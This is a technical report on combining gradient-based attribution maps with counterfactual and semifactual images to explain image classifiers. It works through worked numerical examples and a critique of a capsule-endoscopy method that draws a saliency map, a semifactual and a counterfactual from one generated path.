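# Combining gradient-based attributions with counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

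## What attribution maps and counterfactual images each explain

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The image is given as an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a final step called the softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The scores depend on millions of learned weights, so reading the weights does not explain why a particular photograph got its label.

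*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), names two common ways to explain a single prediction. Feature attribution scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output, and the scores form a heat map called an attribution map or saliency map. Counterfactual explanation looks for a small, meaningful change to the input that would change the output. Some researchers now produce both for the same image because each gives information the other doesn't.

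### Attribution from gradients

The classifier gives image $x$ a score $f(x)$ for the class of interest. The gradient of $f$ has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient directly into a saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among the three channels. The map takes little computation, but it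 can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took a photograph that a network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938 and found most of the high-gradient pixels to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They attributed the failure to saturation, in which the score levels off once the image contains enough evidence for a class, and the gradient of an important pixel can shrink to almost nothing.

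Plain gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely, although the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

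Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's intensity range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because there was no ground truth to compare them with. They conceded that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

Grad-CAM moves the calculation away from the pixels. In the last convolutional layer a network holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern and still keeps a rough spatial layout. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the score over each feature map to get one weight per map, add the maps up with those weights, and set negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

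$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat. The price is resolution. For the networks in the original experiments the map had 14 by 14 cells, which is enough to locate a tiger cat and too coarse to show whether its stripes mattered.

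Integrated Gradients (IG) tackles saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $b$, often plain black, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and add up the gradients on the way. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

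and the attributions have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(b)$$

If a network gives a photograph a score of 0.95 and the black baseline image 0.02, the integrated-gradients attributions sum to 0.93. A one-variable network shows why averaging gradients along a path helps. Let $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient method gives $x$ an attribution of zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in $f$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

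Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, IG attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which is also complete, attributes half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, though they argued that IG is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers four other sets of axioms that single IG out. Accepting an IG map therefore means accepting some axioms as well as a baseline.

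### Counterfactuals and semifactuals

The standard definition of a counterfactual in machine learning comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They hold the trained model fixed and search over inputs:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the counterfactual, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a distance measure. The first term penalises the difference between the model's output and $y'$, and the second penalises the distance between $x'$ and $x$. The algorithm solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the model's output is close enough to $y'$.

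Wachter and colleagues worked with tables of data about people, such as exam scores, and chose a distance measure that leaves most entries unchanged to keep the explanation short. That choice suits images badly. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that a penalty on the number of changed pixels would rule out even a simple change of lighting.

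A semifactual is an altered input that leaves the prediction unchanged. *Even if* (2022) gives the example of a bank that would have refused a loan even if the applicant had earned $500 more a month. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. One of their semifactuals is a handwritten 9 whose loop has opened so far that the digit looks more like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9. Their method generates both counterfactuals and semifactuals by replacing features that are unusual for the other class with typical ones. For a semifactual, it stops before the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It should stop late, because a barely altered image also keeps its class but is uninformative.

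In *This Changes to That*, Vats, Mohammed and colleagues (2022) applied attribution, semifactual and counterfactual explanations to a single medical image. The image shows inflammation from ulcerative colitis and comes from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. The classifier labels the image abnormal.

- **Why?** The attribution map marks the regions behind the label.
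- **Even if** the inflammation were milder, down to the level in the semifactual image, the label would still be "abnormal".
- **If only** the inflammation faded a little further, to the level in the counterfactual image, the label would be "normal".

A doctor can see from the two altered images roughly how much inflammation it takes to change the classifier's answer, which a heat map of the original image doesn't show.

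### Why pixel changes go wrong

The obvious way to minimise the objective, taking gradient steps on the pixels, usually turns a photograph into an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem. DeepFool, a well-known attack, searches for the smallest change that flips a classifier's label, and they called such a change "a counterfactual by a different name".

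In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) use a classifier that labels a photograph of a face "not blond". Gradient steps on the pixels raise the probability of "blond" to about 0.99, yet the difference from the original looks like random noise and the hair is no lighter. They explain that realistic images form a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside the much higher-dimensional space of all pixel arrays. The gradient points straight across the decision boundary, and with so many dimensions, it very likely points off the manifold too. The search soon reaches an array that the classifier labels "blond" but that isn't a realistic image.

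Generative models offer a way to stay on the surface. Such a model is a function $g$ that turns a compact code $z$, a point in its latent space, into a realistic image. The search then changes the code:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(g(z)), \qquad \nabla_z f(g(z)) = J^{\top}\nabla_x f$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $J$ records how each pixel responds to each coordinate of the code. To first order the image moves by $\eta JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f$, so any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce drops out. The classifier and its gradient are the same as before. In Dombrowski and colleagues' example the hair now does turn blond. Their counterfactuals also changed the answers of other, simpler classifiers, which the adversarial examples did not, and this is decent evidence that the edits had real content. Goldwasser and Hooker use much the same procedure with off-the-shelf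 generators and display the images along the way. In one sequence a 6 that the classifier misread as a 0 gradually grows a longer stroke at the top left, until the classifier reads it correctly.

How well this works depends on the generator. Dombrowski and colleagues have their strongest guarantees for normalizing flows, networks that can be run backwards exactly, but flows need a lot of memory for large images, and the more scalable alternatives can lose information. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) adds that ordinary gradient steps in a latent space are not guaranteed to stay on the manifold. With diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, classifier gradients taken on the noisy intermediate images may again produce only adversarial perturbations, according to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023).

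The gradient itself may be the weak point. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) compared several sources of gradients for the same counterfactual search. SmoothGrad improved on the raw gradient, but neither it nor Integrated Gradients matched a smoother copy of the classifier trained for the purpose. The result is useful, but the search then follows the gradients of the copy, which differs slightly from the classifier being explained.

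### Two distinctions that people run together

Vats and colleagues call gradient-based saliency maps model-dependent and counterfactuals model-agnostic, meaning that a counterfactual needs no access to the network's gradients or activations. Kenny and Keane also list explaining without opening the black box as an advantage of counterfactuals. These descriptions confuse what a method needs from the classifier with whether its result explains one prediction or the contrast between two.

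| | Explains one prediction | Explains a contrast between two |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses gradients** | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | Wachter and colleagues; Dombrowski and colleagues; Goldwasser and Hooker |
| **Uses outputs only** | Occlusion (cover a patch, record the change in score) | Vats and colleagues |

The usual labels obscure the case in the top right cell. Wachter and colleagues titled their paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, but they ran their search with ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser, and they credit its efficiency to modern classifiers being differentiable. The reader of such an explanation need not understand the model's internal logic, but whoever computes it this way needs the model's gradients. Some generators are gradient-free. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that distils the classifier into a linear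 function of the latent code and then solves for the edit with a formula.

Integrated gradients (IG) falls between attribution maps and counterfactual images. It produces a heat map of one image, but by the completeness property, the map's values sum to the difference between the model's outputs for that image and for a baseline.

In this report, a counterfactual image is a realistic image close to the original that the classifier puts in a different class. Some attribution papers use "counterfactual" differently. Selvaraju and colleagues use "counterfactual explanations" for a Grad-CAM map with the sign of the gradient reversed, which marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident and involves no new image. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the counterfactuals are darkened copies of the input.

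### What each leaves out, and four ways to join them

An attribution map shows where the high-scoring pixels are, but a bright patch over an ulcer does not show whether the classifier responded to redness, texture or shape, or what would have to be there for the answer to change. The scores also depend on how the method defines importance, which, as Wang and colleagues stress, has no agreed mathematical definition. High scores do not establish that the marked pixels would be enough to produce the label on their own, or that removing them would change it.

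A counterfactual image shows what could be there instead, but not how much each change contributed to the new prediction. If redness and texture both changed, redness alone might have been enough. Different edits can also flip the same prediction, so each counterfactual is only one of several possible answers. Nor does a counterfactual show whether the features it left unchanged matter. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. A semifactual is even more limited, because it shows only that the prediction stays the same under one particular change. Kenny and Keane note that semifactuals are good at convincing people that a classifier is right, which is worrying when the classifier is wrong.

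Researchers have four main ways to combine the explanations:

- **One shared image path.** A generator makes a series of images in which one feature changes by degrees. The semifactual and the counterfactual come from either side of the decision boundary, and the attribution map comes from the differences between images in the series.
- **Counterfactual as baseline.** The counterfactual replaces the black image in IG, so that the attributions divide up the difference in score between the original and its counterfactual.
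- **Attribution as edit mask.** The attribution map comes first and limits where the counterfactual may differ from the original.
- **One shared computation.** A single calculation yields both the attribution scores and the changed image.

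## Taking a saliency map, a semifactual and a counterfactual from one path of images

Vats and colleagues developed their explanation set for capsule endoscopy in response to problems with the usual black baseline in Integrated Gradients (IG). The path from a black image to the photograph consists of dimmed copies that no camera in a gut would take. Doctors learn nothing from these copies, and irrelevant pixels can have abnormal gradients along the path. Vats and colleagues wanted a path of images that all look like real tissue, each with a little less disease than the one before, ending with a healthy gut. The semifactual and the counterfactual are two of the images on such a path, and the saliency map is a weighted average over all of them.

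### Making the path

The images come from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Vats and colleagues trained it for 30 days on about 200,000 unlabelled capsule images. More than half came from only ten patients, which limits the variety of disease the generator could learn. Each image has a latent code $w$ of 512 numbers. The difficulty is finding a direction in which moving $w$ changes something a doctor would recognise.

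For this they used SeFA, short for semantic factorization, a method from Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*. A generator's first operation on its code is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, $y = Aw + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$, where $n$ is a direction of length one, therefore adds $\alpha An$ to $y$, whatever image one starts from. If $An$ is zero, the image does not change at all. Shen and Zhou look for the directions that change $y$ most:

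$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^{\top}n=1}\,\lVert An\rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Computing them takes less than a second and requires no images, labels or further training.

SeFA also makes no use of the classifier, so its ranking reflects how much a direction changes the generator's output, not how much it changes the prediction. In Shen and Zhou's tests on faces, SeFA found no separate direction for eyeglasses, because glasses are too small a variation to rank highly. The nearest direction raised an eyeglasses detector's score by only 0.09, while the gender score moved by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. A method that learns its directions from labelled images raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24. SeFA could miss a small ulcer on a wide stretch of intestinal wall for the same reason.

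SeFA's directions are unlabeled, so someone has to work out which ones show disease. For photographs of faces, existing detectors can be used to label the directions, but Vats and colleagues had none for colitis. They combined images that a doctor had picked as good examples of the disease with images generated by moving along each direction. They then ran t-SNE, which places similar images close together on a two-dimensional map, and kept the directions whose images landed nearest the doctor's examples. *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images* (Vats, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same procedure in more detail. It counts a direction as disease-related if even one of its images fell near an example. This test is loose, so a direction that changes inflammation and camera angle together could pass it.

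The 2023 study gives good evidence that the images look real. Eight specialists tried to tell generated images from real ones and were right about 53% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing, although one reached 58%. Six specialists also graded the severity of disease in 22 generated sequences of five images. Their grades generally rose along the sequences, and they rated the sequences' plausibility at 3.68 out of 5 on average. However, these tests measured how the images look to doctors, and a classifier's score can still change abruptly along a path that looks smooth to a doctor.

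With a direction $a$ in hand, the path is simple to compute:

$$w_j = w_q - \alpha_j a, \qquad i_j = G(w_j)$$

Here $w_q$ is the code of the query (the image to be explained), $G$ is the generator, and $\alpha_j$ goes from 0 to 30 in steps of 2. In the main example, $a$ stands for reddish inflammation, so subtracting more of it makes the inflammation fade.

The formula assumes that the query already has a code, but a photograph from a real patient doesn't, and Vats and colleagues do not describe how to find one. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, 2021) finds it with an encoder, a network that maps any input image to a code. Kenny and Keane run gradient descent on the code until the generated image matches the photograph both in its pixels and in the classifier's internal features. If the match is poor, the whole explanation set describes the reconstruction rather than the patient's image, so it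 is worth at least checking that the classifier gives both about the same score.

### Choosing the two images

The classifier now scores every image on the path. Write $f(i)$ for the probability it gives to "abnormal". The semifactual is the image with the lowest score above 0.5, and the counterfactual is the one with the highest score below 0.5:

$$i_{\mathrm{sf}} = \arg\min_{f(i_j)>0.5} f(i_j), \qquad i_{\mathrm{cf}} = \arg\max_{f(i_j)<0.5} f(i_j)$$

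The scores in the table below are invented. The first image in each row is the query, and the inflammation fades from left to right.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady fall** | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 (semifactual) | 0.41 (counterfactual) | 0.18 |
| **Uneven fall** | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.46 (counterfactual) | 0.58 (semifactual) | 0.41 | 0.18 |

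In the steady case the two chosen images are neighbours, and the answer flips somewhere between their levels of inflammation.

Suppose the steps were twice as large, so that the path held only images 1, 3 and 5. The semifactual would then be image 3, with a score of 0.74. A doctor would wrongly conclude that an image must show at least that much inflammation to be classified as abnormal, when less is enough. Vats and colleagues print a similar example, in which the last four scores are 0.94, 0.78, 0.48 and 0.08. The image at 0.48 makes a good counterfactual, but the best available semifactual, at 0.78, is well inside the abnormal class. The 2023 study found that very small steps give images that hardly differ, that large ones can skip subtle abnormalities, and that a step size of 2 is suitable for most directions. One improvement would be to find the two neighbouring images between which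 the classification changes and keep halving the interval between their codes. Five halvings shrink the gap by a factor of 32 and need only five more images.

An uneven fall in the score is a bigger problem. In the second row of the table, the rule picks image 3 as the counterfactual and image 4 as the semifactual, so the "normal" image shows more inflammation than the "abnormal" one. The explanation contradicts itself, because a slight improvement would change the answer but a larger one would not. Smaller steps don't help, because the rule sorts images by score and ignores their order on the path. Taking the first crossing instead would give images 2 and 3, which are in the right order, but it would hide that the classification changes twice more, which is probably the most useful thing a developer could learn from this path. Vats and colleagues say they set out to align visible change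 with the classifier's score, but they do not report how many of their paths had steadily falling scores.

Some paths may never cross 0.5 and so contain no counterfactual. In that case, fading this one sign as far as the path goes does not change the classifier's answer.

### Computing the saliency map

Vats and colleagues write that they build the map from "directional derivatives" along the chosen attribute. A directional derivative is the rate at which something changes as one starts to move in a given direction, and it has a sign. The formula they print is something else, the absolute difference between two generated images:

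$$\mathrm{Diff}(i_q, i_j) = \left|\frac{G(w_q)-G(w_j)}{1}\right|$$

The denominator is 1 however far apart the two codes are. This expression doesn't involve the classifier, so a map made only of these differences would be the same for every classifier. It would show where the generator changes the image when it removes inflammation.

The classifier does come in, however, in the step-by-step procedure printed as Algorithm 1 of the paper. The procedure runs each image on the path through the classifier, backpropagates, and collects the gradient with respect to that image's pixels. It then multiplies each gradient, pixel by pixel, by the difference for the same image and averages the products over the $k$ images:

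$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla f(i_j)\cdot \mathrm{Diff}(i_q,i_j)$$

The last step, "mean thresholding", presumably keeps only the pixels with values above the map's average. The full explanation set needs a differentiable classifier, although the semifactual and the counterfactual need only the classifier's scores.

A pixel gets a high value only if it both changes along the path and affects the classifier's output in the changed images. For example, if an image contains a polyp and inflammation, and the path fades only the inflammation, the polyp's pixels stay almost the same. Their value is therefore close to zero, even if the polyp alone would have been enough for the label "abnormal". The map is narrower in scope than an ordinary saliency map because it shows only the pixels that the classifier treats as evidence of the sign of disease that the path fades.

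The formula resembles Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies gradients along a path by a difference between images, but it lacks the completeness property. In an invented example with two pixels, let the score be $f = x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ measures redness in one place and $x_2$ paleness in another. As the inflammation fades over four equal steps, $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, so the score drops by 2, and each pixel is responsible for half of the drop. Integrated Gradients, with the last image as its baseline, gives each pixel an attribution of 1. Algorithm 1 uses absolute differences, which for each pixel are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and average 0.625. The gradient is $+1$ for the first pixel and $-1$ for the second, so the values are $+0.625$ and $-0.625$. They sum to zero, and thresholding at the mean removes the second pixel from the map. Tissue that turns pale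 as it heals may count as much for the classifier as tissue that stops being red, but the printed formula gives the two opposite signs because it takes the absolute value of the differences.

Vats and colleagues weight each image by the difference, which they describe as a measure of similarity to the query. But a difference grows as images become less alike, so the images farthest from the query tend to count most, and the query's own gradient has a weight of zero. This is the opposite of weighting by similarity, though it could be defended because a saturated classifier often has uninformative gradients at the query. *medXGAN*, by Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, stays closer to the original method. It uses a healthy version of the image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and interpolates in the latent space.

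### How the map scored

Vats and colleagues tested the map on 50 images with the softmax information curve, which shows the classifier's score as more of a map's highest-ranked pixels become visible. A larger area under the curve is better.

| Map | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.934 |
| Vats and colleagues | 0.818 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.778 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.744 |
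| Random | 0.677 |

Guided Integrated Gradients is a variant of IG that chooses its path to avoid pixels with large gradients. Scores are best compared with the random map's 0.677, which requires no information about the classifier. The new map scored 0.141 above that and Integrated Gradients 0.257, so the path of realistic images gained a little over half as much as the straight line from a baseline. In the accepted manuscript, Vats and colleagues call the maps "comparable or better" than others on this measure. Their word in the published version's abstract, "competitive", is more accurate.

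They suspect that the measure favours maps that mark the smallest region with an effect, as Integrated Gradients does, over maps that mark every contributing region, as theirs is meant to. They may be right, but they did not test this, and restricting the map to a single attribute would produce the same result. A map that omits all evidence except inflammation will leave some of the classifier's score unrecovered. Combining the maps from several disease directions and checking whether the area rises could separate the two explanations.

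The test covered only the saliency map. Vats and colleagues also claim that the whole set of explanations is consistent in the neighbourhood of an image and can reveal causal relationships between image content and the outcome. They support both claims with pictures. For consistency, they show a path on which the regions outside the inflamed area change very little, but they do not report the size of that change or how much the saliency map changes from one image to the next. The causal claim assumes that the path changes only one biomarker, which SeFA does not guarantee.

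### Nearest to the boundary or farthest from the query

Vats and colleagues want the semifactual to show the least abnormality that still counts as abnormal, so they look for the image closest to the decision boundary. Most other work treats semifactuals as a way to persuade people, and so considers the best one to be the farthest from the query. For example, a loan applicant told "even if you trebled your salary, you would still not get the loan" will accept the refusal more readily than one told the same about a small raise.

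Kenny and Keane adopted distance as their measure when they tested PIECE, their method of replacing features that are unusual for the other class. These features come from the classifier's last layer before the output. PIECE uses the training images that the classifier puts in the other class to estimate how often and how strongly each feature is active. A value counts as unusual if its probability in that class is below 5%. PIECE goes through the unusual values from least to most probable and replaces each one only if that moves the prediction towards the other class. A GAN then produces an image whose features match the edited ones.

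Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with two other methods on 60 correctly classified handwritten digits. The other two take gradient steps in the GAN's latent space and, like PIECE, stop just before the prediction changes. The sum of absolute pixel differences between each digit and its semifactual was significantly larger for PIECE. It was also larger when they stopped every method a quarter, half or three quarters of the way. This is not very surprising, because the other two methods were designed to make minimal edits. The results also show that semifactuals taken at the last step before the boundary can be at different distances from the original image. Some measures of plausibility got worse as the semifactuals moved further from the original.

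On a single path, the two aims often lead to the same image. If the score falls at every step and each image differs more from the query than the last, the final image before the crossing is both the nearest to the boundary and the farthest from the query, as with image 4 in the steady row of the table. The two aims can lead to different images if the score rises partway along the path. With invented scores of 0.97, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.41, the second image is nearest to the boundary and the third is the farthest from the query that keeps its class.

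The semifactual farthest from the query and the one closest to the boundary differ much more once the search may leave the path. A change in lighting, for example, might alter every pixel of an endoscopy image without changing the score, because it moves the image parallel to the boundary. The resulting semifactual can be extremely far from the query, and it shows the doctor that lighting doesn't matter to the classifier. A semifactual just short of the boundary, shown next to its counterfactual, shows the doctor how much inflammation matters. This second kind is more useful in an explanation set that includes a counterfactual.

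Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, consider one semifactual better than another if it is both farther from the query and closer to the boundary. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), computing semifactuals is computationally hard for almost every kind of model except linear models and decision trees. Scanning a path of 16 images avoids this difficulty because it finds only the best image on that path, not the best among all possible inputs.

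Whether a counterfactual helps in finding a good semifactual is a separate question, and it bears on the decision to take both from one path. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, compared four methods that use a counterfactual as a guide, PIECE among them, with four that do not. They ran all eight on seven datasets and used five measures:

- distance from the query, where farther is better;
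- plausibility, the distance to the nearest real data point;
- confusability, how easily the semifactual could pass for a member of the other class;
- robustness to small changes in the query;
- sparsity, which rewards changing few features.

Guidance made no clear difference. Guided and unguided methods alternated in the overall ranking, and the top method, Most Distant Neighbor, was unguided. Aryal and Keane proposed it in 2023 as a deliberately naive benchmark. It searches the existing data for a case in the same class that shares many features with the query but differs greatly on one. It did well on confusability and plausibility, partly because it only returns real cases, but was mediocre on the other three measures. No method did well on every measure. C2C-VAE, a guided method that learns the differences between classes, ranked first for robustness and second for distance, but its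 semifactuals were so far from the query that they were hard to tell from counterfactuals. The same objection applies to an endoscopy image with a score of 0.51, because an image chosen for its closeness to the boundary will tend to do badly on confusability.

PIECE performed quite differently here than on handwritten digits. It ranked seventh of eight for distance on five of the seven datasets, though it was among the best for sparsity. Aryal and Keane had to adapt it because they tested only tabular data, on subjects such as loans and diabetes, so the result is weak evidence about PIECE on images. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect a better semifactual merely because the same search also produces the counterfactual. The argument for a shared path has to be that it makes the two images easy to compare, since they differ by one small step in one attribute.

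More recent work also takes attributions along the path. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of a man with a credit score of 550 whose bank approves a loan of $20,000 and would still approve one of $65,000. The method creates ten intermediate applications between the two amounts and uses the attribution method SHAP to compute each feature's contribution to the approval at every step. As the loan grows, the contribution of the loan amount falls and that of the credit score rises, although the score never changes. The explanation can then add that he could borrow $65,000 because his credit score is good enough. Among roughly 10,000 of the best semifactuals from earlier methods, 89% showed this pattern, and in a small study people preferred explanations that included the reason.

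Algorithm 1 would hide such a pattern because it averages the gradients over the whole path. Vats and colleagues mention that their method can produce a saliency map for every image on the path, not only the query. These maps might show the classifier relying more on an ulcer as the inflammation around it fades, but nobody has yet reported that experiment. Aryal and Keane leave images to future work.

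## Using a counterfactual image as the baseline for gradients

Vats and colleagues removed the black baseline by replacing the whole path with generated images. A smaller change keeps the formula of Integrated Gradients (IG) and its straight path to the original image, but starts that path at a counterfactual image. IG allows this because Sundararajan and colleagues defined it in 2016 for any path of inputs. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) describes versions of IG and of a simpler gradient method that use a counterfactual as the reference, and researchers have since studied when and why this substitution helps.

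An image with two pixels is enough to show what is at stake. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier's disease score is

$$f(x) = 3(1-x_1) + x_2 - 1.1$$

The image to explain is $(0,\,0.8)$, which scores 2.7. Its dark first pixel is the lesion. Because $f$ is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, $-3$ for the first pixel and $+1$ for the second. Each attribution is therefore the pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by its gradient.

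| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attribution of pixel 1 (lesion) | Attribution of pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| White, (1, 1) | −0.1 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Counterfactual, (0.9, 0.8) | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

With the black baseline, the lesion receives zero attribution because it is black too. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this mistake, since both baselines satisfy it. The attributions sum to $2.7-1.9=0.8$ for the black baseline and to $2.7-0=2.7$ for the counterfactual. The sum is smaller for the black baseline because the classifier already gives the black image a high disease score. A white baseline works better here only because this lesion is dark, and it would miss a white lesion.

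The last row also shows a drawback of a counterfactual baseline. The second pixel adds 0.8 to the disease score, but its attribution is zero because it has the same value in both images. IG multiplies by $x_i-b_i$, so every pixel that the counterfactual leaves unchanged gets exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. A second sign of disease that the generator leaves in place is therefore missing from the map, like the polyp in the earlier example.

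The attributions also depend on which counterfactual is the baseline. The image $(0.7,\,0.2)$ also scores 0, and using it as the baseline gives the two pixels 2.1 and 0.6, a different split of the same total, 2.7.

### Semantic missingness

A baseline should represent the absence of whatever the classifier detects, a property that researchers call missingness. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines what this should mean for medical images, where disease often appears as something missing. In a pneumothorax, air has entered the space around the lung, and the X-ray can show a dark area where lung tissue should be. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow, and several of the disorders it detects involve weak or missing pressure. In both cases, an all-zero baseline resembles the disease.

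They distinguish two standards. Basic missingness requires only that the baseline contain no evidence for the class, $f(b)\approx 0$. Semantic missingness has three conditions:

1. $f(b)\approx 0$, as before;
2. $b$ lies on the data manifold, so it could be a real scan;
3. $\lVert b-x\rVert_2$ is small, so it resembles the scan being explained.

An image that meets all three conditions is a counterfactual. A black image fails the second and usually the third, and in the two-pixel example it also fails the first. A healthy scan from another patient meets the first two but fails the third because the anatomy is different.

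The first condition is ambiguous. If $f$ is a probability, a value near 0 means that the disease is very unlikely according to the classifier. If $f$ is a logit, the raw score before the softmax, a value near 0 usually means that the prediction is uncertain. Geiger and colleagues allow both kinds of output, and one of their generators continues until the classifier gives the healthy class a probability of 0.99. This is far past the decision boundary, whereas Vats and colleagues pick their counterfactual at the boundary. Suppose the query has a disease probability of 0.97. The attributions sum to 0.56 with a counterfactual at 0.41, and to 0.96 with one at 0.01. The first map shows what changes the decision, and the second shows what separates the scan from a clearly healthy one. An explanation set that displays one counterfactual and computes its map from the other would mix these two explanations.

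### What the two propositions prove

Geiger and colleagues first consider a perfect counterfactual baseline $CF^*$. It has a neutral prediction and equals $x$ everywhere except on a minimal set $S$ of pixels, which they call causal, and the difference in prediction depends only on the pixels in $S$. They prove in their first proposition that IG then gives zero to every pixel outside $S$, because the factor $x_i-CF^*_i$ is zero there. By completeness, the attributions inside $S$ therefore sum to $f(x)-f(CF^*)$.

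The proof requires only that the pixels outside $S$ be the same in both images, and it doesn't assume that the pixels in $S$ are causal. An adversarial example that changed only five background pixels would also produce a map confined to those pixels, and the map would look just as clean. The proposition therefore supports a medical conclusion only if we assume that the counterfactual changed the medically relevant pixels.

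No real generator is perfect, so the second proposition deals with approximations. If $\delta$ is the distance between a baseline $b$ and $CF^*$, then

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;CF^*)\rVert_2 \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x-CF^*\rVert_2+G\Big)\,\delta$$

$G$ bounds the size of every partial derivative along the paths, and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change from one image to the next. There are two terms because the baseline $b$ affects both the path and the multiplier $x-b$. Moving the baseline by $\delta$ shifts the start of the path by $\delta$ but leaves its end fixed, so the average shift is $\delta/2$ and the average gradient changes by at most $L\delta/2$. This change is multiplied by the difference between $x$ and $CF^*$. The multiplier $x-b$ also changes by $\delta$, and this change multiplies a gradient of size at most $G$.

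In the two-pixel example, $L=0$ and $G=3$. The white baseline is 0.22 away from the counterfactual, so its attributions can be off by at most 0.67, and they are off by 0.36. The black baseline is 1.20 away, so its attributions can be off by at most 3.61, and they are off by 2.82.

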